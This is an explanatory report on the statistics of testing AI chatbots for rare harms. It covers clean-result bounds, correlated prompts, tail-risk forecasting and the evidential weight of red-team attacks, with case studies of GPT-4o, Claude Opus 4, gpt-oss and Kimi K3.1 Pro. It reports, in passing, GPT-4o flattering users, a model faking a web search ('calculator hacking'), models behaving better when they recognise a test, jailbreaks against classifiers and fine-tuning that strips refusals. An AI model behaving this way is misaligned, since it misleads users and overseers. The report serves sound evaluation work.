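The second row is the size of the largest of eight public test sets that Kaur examined. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that over a million queries, a system that is right 99.9% of the time fails about 1,000 times, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails about ten times. A test with 520 prompts can hardly distinguish between the two systems, because the worse one would pass every prompt 59% of the time and the better one 99.5%.

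The upper bound is the highest failure rate that fits the result reasonably well, not the most likely rate. If one supplier reports no failures in 520 prompts and another none in 2,100, the first supplier's bound is four times as high only because its test was shorter. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 52 prompts for each. The bound for each kind is 5.6%, and so is the average of the ten bounds, although the whole test shows that the average rate is probably below 0.57%. The hospital should use the pooled bound for the overall rate. If it cares most about overdoses, the relevant figure is 5.6%, because only 52 prompts tested for them.

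### How much a clean result should change the odds

A bound doesn't tell the hospital how strongly to believe that the chatbot is safe enough. For that, Kaur compares two possibilities. In one, the harm rate (the probability that an input from the pool produces a harmful answer) is p1, which is too high to accept. In the other, it is p0, which is acceptable. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p1)^n in the first case and (1 − p0)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

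LR = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n.

The hospital multiplies its earlier odds that the chatbot is unsafe by this number to get its new odds. Kaur sets p0 at half of p1 because halving harm is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.

Suppose the hospital starts with even odds that the chatbot is unsafe, and would refuse a harm rate of 1 in 100 but accept 1 in 200. With 520 clean prompts, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^520, or 0.073, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 14, a probability of 7%. If the hospital would instead refuse 1 in 1,000 and accept 1 in 2,000, the same result gives a ratio of 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it falls to 49%.

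Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio:

n = ln(LR) / ln[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)].

For a twofold change at a harm rate of 1 in 100, this is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99/0.995) = 137.6, so the hospital needs 138 prompts. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table, which agree with Kaur's.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean prompts for a twofold change in the odds | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
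|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

If the unacceptable rate is ten times lower, the hospital needs about ten times as many prompts. Choosing a stricter p0 helps little. Even if the alternative to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 were zero, a twofold change would still take 693 clean prompts, half of Kaur's number.

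Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop building bigger lists and rely on other kinds of evidence. Developers could instead have the judge flag borderline answers too, which are more common and so take fewer prompts to test for. The hospital, for example, could count every dose that differs from the leaflet instead of only doses above the licensed maximum. But the test would then show that small errors are rare, and the hospital would need some reason to think that dangerous errors become rarer along with them.

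### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Intuition suggests that a single failure should count for more than any number of successes. Whether it does depends on the harm rate in question. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n prompts is

(p1 / p0) × [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^(n − 1).

With 520 prompts and p0 at half of p1, the two results change the odds as follows.

| Unacceptable harm rate | No failures | One failure |
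|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards safe | 6.8 times towards safe |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards safe | 1.8 times towards safe |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards safe | 1.5 times towards unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards safe | 1.9 times towards unsafe |

A chatbot that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails half as often should fail two or three times. The single failure in the top row is fewer than either number, so it favours the safer possibility. Kaur calculates that one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than none.

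This comparison concerns how often the chatbot fails. If the hospital asks instead whether the chatbot can ever be made to give a lethal dose, one confirmed example nearly answers the question, and a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. Kaur warns that judging a failure by one question and a clean result by the other can make the failure look many times more informative.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

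How far the odds must fall before release depends on what each mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe chatbot divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. Release is the cheaper choice on average if

(probability that it is unsafe) × L ≤ (probability that it is safe).

In other words, the odds that the chatbot is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. Since the new odds are the earlier odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the clean result is strong enough when

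LR ≤ 1 / (L × O).

A regulator who considers a bad release 100 times as serious as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. The last column of the sample-size table gives the number of clean prompts this requires: 915 for a harm rate of 1 in 100, which is feasible, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000, which few organisations would attempt. Suppose the hospital considers a bad release 20 times as serious as a needless delay and, after some encouraging early trials, puts the odds that the chatbot is unsafe at 1 to 4. It then needs a ratio of 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.2, which takes 320 clean prompts at 1 in 100 and 3,217 at 1 in 1,000. The supplier's 520 are enough for the first standard but far too few for the second.

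The ratio the formula requires also depends heavily on the starting odds. A supplier who accepted the cost ratio of 100 but was confident enough to start at odds of 1 to 100 would need a ratio of only 1, which requires no testing. The hospital should therefore agree the starting odds and the pass mark before the test, and should not take the odds from the supplier.

Using the upper bound instead of starting odds would not avoid the difficulty. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations about costs, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A hospital that treated 5,700 failures per million as its forecast might reject a chatbot that was safer than its overworked telephone line. Engineers who certify safety-critical software have developed a compromise. In *Conservative Software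 Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) take a collection of starting beliefs and calculate the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them would support after the test. The hospital could similarly ask its pharmacists and the supplier for their starting odds and check whether the decision depends on whose odds it uses.

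### Attacks that cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones

The same reasoning works for red teamers who search for failures. Let q1 be the probability that a given procedure breaks an unsafe system, and q0 the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. If the procedure fails n times in independent trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe chatbot 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the chatbot is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unacceptable harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need to run about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list without a harmful response to get as much evidence.

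If the team would break either kind of chatbot 90% of the time, neither a failure nor a success changes the odds, because the ratios are 0.1/0.1 and 0.9/0.9, which both equal 1. If the team would instead break a safe chatbot 85% of the time, five separate failures to break the hospital's chatbot would be weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. An attack success rate estimates how often the attack works on one system, so we can't use it to tell which of these cases applies.

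This happens when the judge counts harmless answers as failures, as with the request for tips on dating apps. It can also happen when attackers are skilled enough to break every system they test, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts have so far. When such attackers break another system, that alone is no reason to think it worse than the others.

To learn q1, testers need a reference model they know is unsafe, which serves as a positive control. The hospital could ask the supplier for a copy of the chatbot with its safeguards removed and have several teams attack it without telling them which version they have. Nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result provides without knowing how often attacks succeed against an unsafe model. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report their attacks' success rate against them.

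Even with a reference model, the estimate of q1 may be rough. If nine of ten teams break the model, the 95% confidence interval for q1 runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q0 still at 10%, one unsuccessful attack on the real chatbot would change the odds by a factor of two instead of nine. The reference model should also be about as unsafe as the chatbots the hospital wants to reject, because almost any attack will break a model with no safeguards. If the real chatbot behaves better because it recognises the test, the q1 measured on the reference model will be too high.

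Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a system that everyone accepts as safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0 when no good estimate exists, which errs on the side of giving a clean result too little weight.

### Similar prompts count for less

All these formulas assume independent trials, but near-copies such as those in AdvBench tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups averaging m members, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, then

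- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ;
- effective sample size = n / design effect.

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted just 58 distinct harmful behaviours among AdvBench's prompts, about nine prompts for each. Nobody knows the correlation for the hospital's chatbot, but the table shows how much it matters.

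| Correlation within a behaviour | Effective number of prompts | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 289 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 104 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 58 | 5.0% |

Correlations in real tests can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. *FUSE* (2026), which evaluates dangerous capabilities, found less repetition in a set of 200 harmful queries, of which 162 were effectively unique. Treating all 200 as independent made the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

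Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion about what a rate describes. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. So 1.2% of prompts had a problem, but readers could not work out the percentage of responses that did, which is what users would experience. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad.

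The usual corrections work poorly for clean results. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen a confidence interval when results in the same group resemble each other. But the formula uses differences between scores, so it gives an error of zero for a clean result, where every score is the same. For the same reason, the hospital can't estimate the correlation from a clean result and has to take it from earlier tests that produced some failures. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that clustered errors tend to be too small when a test draws on few sources, and that pilot studies are usually too small to measure the correlation well. When *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on grouped questions, only the interval from a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every sample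 size. Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends publishing the ordinary bound beside one from a model that includes the grouping.

Software engineers have shown that correlation between tests can do more than widen the interval. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe scenarios in which a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. A very long clean run may mean the software is reliable, but it may also mean the tests keep repeating one easy case. The hospital would learn more from a hundred prompts that its pharmacists had made as different as possible than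 from another five hundred variations on requests for hacking tutorials.

### From one source of inputs to another

Even with more prompts and better corrections, the hospital learns only about the pool that the prompts came from. Kaur argues that a clean result on one source of inputs places no upper bound on the harm rate for another. Suppose the chatbot fails on every message that gives a child's weight and on nothing else. If such messages make up one in a million of the test pool, a test of 520 prompts will almost certainly be clean. But if they make up 30% of what patients send, the chatbot will fail 30% of the time in real use. The test result doesn't rule this out, nor would it rule out a share of 99%.

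To apply the test's bound to real use, the hospital needs an assumption about how the two sets of messages differ. It could simply assume that no kind of message is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in use then can't be more than k times the harm rate in the test. If 2% of the test prompts concern children's doses and 20% of patients' questions do, k is at least 10, and the bound rises from 0.57% to at least 5.7%. If the test contains no such prompts, no value of k satisfies the assumption. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench differ measurably from ordinary queries. The hospital can't calculate k from that finding, but it can't assume k is close to 1 either.

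Reliability engineers include the source of inputs in their definitions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, given how often each kind of task arises in practice. By that definition, a model's reliability depends on where it is used, so the same chatbot could be reliable in a pharmacy and unreliable on a children's ward.

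OpenAI's replays of past conversations show how well a bound might carry over when the two sources are close. Williams and colleagues predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall and how often 20 kinds of it would occur, then measured the real rates after release. Most forecasts of these rates were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

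Most of that error came from differences between the simulated software and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A hospital that tests the chatbot without its real leaflets and filters could make a similar mistake. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The hospital, which has no conversations from an earlier chatbot, could therefore still learn something from questions to its telephone line, even though people write and speak differently.

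For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as simulation. Simulation was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a buyer would want to know about.

### What a 90% pass mark implies

A model that just meets the 90% mark set by the Standardization Administration of China, with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, has a 95% upper bound of 11.7% on its true rate of unacceptable answers, according to the formulas. At that rate, a million uses would produce 117,000 unacceptable answers, if users' questions resembled those in the question bank.

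The standard compares the observed score with the pass mark and leaves no margin for chance. A model whose true score was exactly 90% would pass about 53% of the time, and one whose true score was 89% would pass about 17%. If the provider of the second model could draw five fresh samples and report the best, its chance of passing would rise to about 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the true score is at least 90%, a provider would need an observed score of at least 91.6%, or at most 84 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

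A test of 1,000 answers gives strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. A result of 100 failures is more than 900 million times as likely if the true failure rate is 10% than if it is 5%. But if all 1,000 answers were acceptable, the odds of a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 would fall by only 5%. If the sample included ten questions about endangering someone's health and the model answered all ten acceptably, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on such questions would be 26%. A percentage pass mark can therefore keep out models that often misbehave, but a hospital worried about one fatal dose in 10,000 conversations would learn almost nothing from a pass.

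### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even very large tests miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from tests with no observed failures by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful answer. A query that would produce one once in 10,000 attempts is a much stronger warning than a query that would do so once in ten billion, but both may get refusals when testers try them only once.

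The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the most dangerous test queries to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that share against the score.
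4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Step 3 gives a nearly straight line for one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

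To illustrate what the line implies, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

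Each tenfold increase in queries moves the logarithm of the probability a third of the way to zero. Even if the testers have never seen a harmful answer, they should expect at least one of 100,000 similar queries to produce one about once in every 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would answer with a particular harmful text, made forecasts from small samples of the queries, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts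 that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give developers false confidence. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores and had an average error of a factor of about 250.

The probability of one text is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

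These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the same program wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the distribution or adversaries who adapt to the model. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the line to hold at larger scales, but ten points from one test are weak evidence for a forecast about billions of conversations.

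### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs fewer answers, based on a statistical technique called importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this unsafe copy, and then corrects for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the copy. If 40% of the copy's answers are harmful, and each is 1/4,000 as probable under the real model as under the copy, the estimate is 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000.

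The estimates matched those from brute force while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also avoids counting independent failures, which Kaur's sample sizes depend on. But the unsafe copy must produce the same kinds of harmful answers that the real model occasionally does, or the estimate will miss some of them.

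Angell and colleagues asked five small models 313 plainly harmful questions, without using a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. In the brute-force test, which randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Llama looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5 7B in the first test but less safe in the second.

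Rewording the questions mattered even more. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. Many test sets use a single prompt per risk, so their estimates can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the questions in the second group were rewordings of ones in the first, which made the task much easier than forecasting what strangers will ask. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the hospital lacks, although the supplier may have it. So far the researchers have applied it only to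 single questions and to models that do not reason at length before answering.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's internals. A program turns random numbers into strings of words, finds the strings that produce the longest or most repetitive answers, and moves in stages towards more extreme ones. At each stage it records the share of strings whose answers are extreme enough to reach the next. Multiplying these shares gives the probability of the final, extreme behaviour, so three stages with shares of 1 in 10 give a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method can take as few as 200 queries. But few users write random strings, and the probabilities changed substantially when the researchers generated the strings differently. The researchers say the results are for comparing models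 under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### Assumed harm rates and attackers who adapt

Kaur's calculations start from an assumed harm rate, although the test was supposed to discover that rate. Kaur concedes that published rates for leading models are sparse and that the ones in the calculations are "defensible rather than authoritative". This is a problem when somebody uses an assumed rate to declare a test adequate, but much less of one when p1 is a requirement. The hospital can decide that it would refuse a chatbot with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 without knowing the chatbot's true rate, and the table then gives the number of prompts needed. The starting odds and the correlation between prompts remain uncertain, but the hospital can try a range of values for both.

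Attackers who adapt are a more serious difficulty because they don't draw messages from any fixed pool. If one message in a billion gets the chatbot to give a lethal dose, patients will almost certainly never send it, but a persistent attacker may find it and publish it. Bounds on failures per million uses are then irrelevant. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using a few attempts at each request to predict the success rate after many. This accounts for an attacker who keeps trying the same method, but not for one who invents a new method after each refusal.

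Kaur treats a whole campaign as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, they count as one trial. A second trial requires a different expert who starts without knowing anything about the first attempt. By this count, the hospital's 10,000 messages from two hired attackers amount to at most two trials, or one if the attackers shared notes.

The rule behind the 0.57% puts the 95% upper bound on the next campaign's chance of success at 63% if three independent campaigns all fail. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 failed campaigns, and even then it applies only to attackers like the ones the hospital hired, using methods known at the time. With the invented rates of 90% and 10%, however, the likelihood ratio from three failed campaigns cuts the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by a factor of 729. The two results are compatible because the likelihood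 ratio compares only very weak and very strong chatbots. A chatbot that a skilled attacker breaks half the time would survive three campaigns 12.5% of the time, and the hospital would presumably not want to release that one either.

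## Making the release decision and checking it afterwards

The hospital cannot release the chatbot as it stands, because four attacks succeeded and the pass mark allowed none. The supplier could add a filter, the hospital could stop the chatbot from discussing doses, or pharmacists could use it before patients do. The hospital cannot choose between these options from the attack results alone. It also has to consider how much patients would gain from the chatbot, and how quickly staff could notice a dangerous answer and switch it off.

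### Why a red-team report is not proof of readiness

An agent can complete every test task and still be unfit for release because nobody is responsible for it, nobody is watching it, or nobody can restore the previous version. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* proposes an index that puts these matters beside the test results. It gives an agent four scores from 0 to 100:

- *evaluation* (E), for its behaviour in tests, including attacks;
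- *context* (Q), for the quality of the instructions, documents and tool descriptions it works with;
- *compliance* (C), for evidence that it meets the rules that apply to it;
- *governance* (G), for ownership, approval, monitoring and the means to withdraw it.

With equal weights, the combined score is the geometric mean, (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4). Suppose the hospital's chatbot scores 95, 90 and 85 on the first three but 20 on governance, because nobody has agreed who may switch it off. The geometric mean is about 62, compared with an ordinary average of 72.5. The low governance score reduces the geometric mean more than the average, but the three high scores still partly hide it.

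The index therefore caps the total score just below the minimum for considering release if there is a critical safety failure or missing evidence on a mandatory rule, however good the other scores are. The four successful attacks would presumably count as a critical safety failure, so the chatbot would be blocked from release.

The hard blocks are the most useful part of the proposal, and they work much like the hospital's pass mark. The combined score is harder to trust. The paper's author works for the company whose software calculates it, and the validation tested whether low scores predicted failures on unseen traps from that same software. That doesn't show whether the scores predict failures with real patients. The hospital could use the four headings as a checklist and ignore the combined score.

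### Options between yes and no

| Option | What the hospital might do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Let only pharmacists use the chatbot, and have them check each answer before passing it on | Pharmacists write differently from patients, so the trial may miss failures that patients would cause |
| Narrower function | Let it explain leaflets but send every question about doses to a pharmacist | It may fail to recognise a question about doses |
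| Added filter | Have a second model block any dose above the licensed maximum | Attackers may get past the filter, and it may block correct answers |
| Staged release | Start with one clinic and expand if nothing goes wrong | The first stage may be too small to reveal a rare failure |

Each of these would change the system or its users, so the hospital would have to test again. If it adds a filter, it should rerun the four attacks that worked and also hire new attackers.

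A restricted release can be justified on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm. The hospital considered releasing an unsafe chatbot to all patients 20 times as serious as a needless delay, so the odds that the chatbot was unsafe had to be no higher than 1 to 20. If pharmacists check every answer, an unsafe chatbot will mostly waste their time, and releasing it might be only twice as serious as a needless delay. Odds of 1 to 2 would then be low enough.

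The size of each stage also affects which failures it is likely to reveal. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000, a first stage of 200 conversations has only an 18% chance of including at least one, while a stage of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A manager who expands the release after 200 conversations without a dangerous answer has learned little about failures that rare.

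All of this assumes that the hospital can reverse its decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or replace it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) are already on other people's computers. Of the four decisions below, two concerned hosted models and two concerned models whose weights the developer published or planned to publish.

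### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

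Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and personality, had experts talk to it, checked its safety, and ran an A/B test comparing it with another version among a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. No test used in the launch decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been working on related problems.

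The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

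The A/B test was badly suited to finding this failure because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and such ratings were among the measures in its A/B tests, so the same kind of approval helped both to shape the model and to clear it for release.

In OpenAI's defence, the testers were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. But even a vague warning can justify a few more days of testing, if not cancelling a launch. OpenAI concluded it had made the wrong call. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.

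### Anthropic tightens safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic also had to weigh quantitative results against testers' unease, and it took the more cautious option. Its policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. A model needs Level 3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also requires Level 3 when the company has not yet established that a model is far enough below that threshold.

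The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the tests. They included these:

| Test | Threshold | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model | Risk acceptable if the model multiplies scores by 2.8 or less; significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out Level 3; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
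| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 |
| Design DNA that would assemble into a virus and evade screening | Succeeds for at least one virus | No success |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity experts | No number; experts judge the added risk | Substantially more risk at some steps, but critical errors remained |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either side of each average. If those margins describe uncertainty about the averages, the true average with Opus 4 could be as little as 1.3 times the average without it (50/38) or as much as 6.3 times (76/12), a range that includes both thresholds. The result of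 2.53 was therefore weak evidence that the model was below 2.8. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and someone with a written plan would still have much to do to produce a weapon.

One internal team wrote up the results, another criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. They released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, although they had not determined that it needed them. They released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had raised scores by a factor of 1.70, at Level 2.

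Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new safeguards. Classifiers read users' messages and the model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors check for attacks that got through. The company pays outsiders who report jailbreaks that work across many requests, and aims to train the classifiers against newly found jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its biology prompts, but outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it can fix.

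Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and because it expected to improve them through use. The protections required some extra computing and wrongly blocked some legitimate questions. Caution was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI in April, because Anthropic could still release its model.

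Anthropic had said it might remove Claude Opus 4's protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them, but it still uses similar safeguards on newer models. It deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

### OpenAI tests the worst case before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and retrain. Testing the models as released would have revealed little about what a determined attacker could do with them, so OpenAI staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

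The staff assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one of this quality from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

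One biology test shows why the extra training was necessary. On long questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, the model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. A buyer who saw only the first score might have thought the model lacked the knowledge.

The retrained model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, and it could not complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on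 a private copy of some software, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. It mentioned health care in places where cost and privacy rule out hosted models as one of the benefits.

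OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models that it had not retrained, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. The weakness of this comparison is that the baseline keeps rising. Two of the rival models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. If every developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight release, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking like a big change. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

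### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish, and said that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

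The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, which is small compared with the new model's gain over its predecessor, Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Kimi K3 had scored 33%, and the new model scored 48 points higher even after filtering. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. That aim makes sense if the limit includes hosted models, the best of which were well ahead of Kimi K3, but K3.1 Pro could well raise the limit among models that anyone can download.

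Moonshot published the weights so that more organisations could use the model to check their own software for flaws. This is a real benefit, though attackers can also use the model to find flaws.

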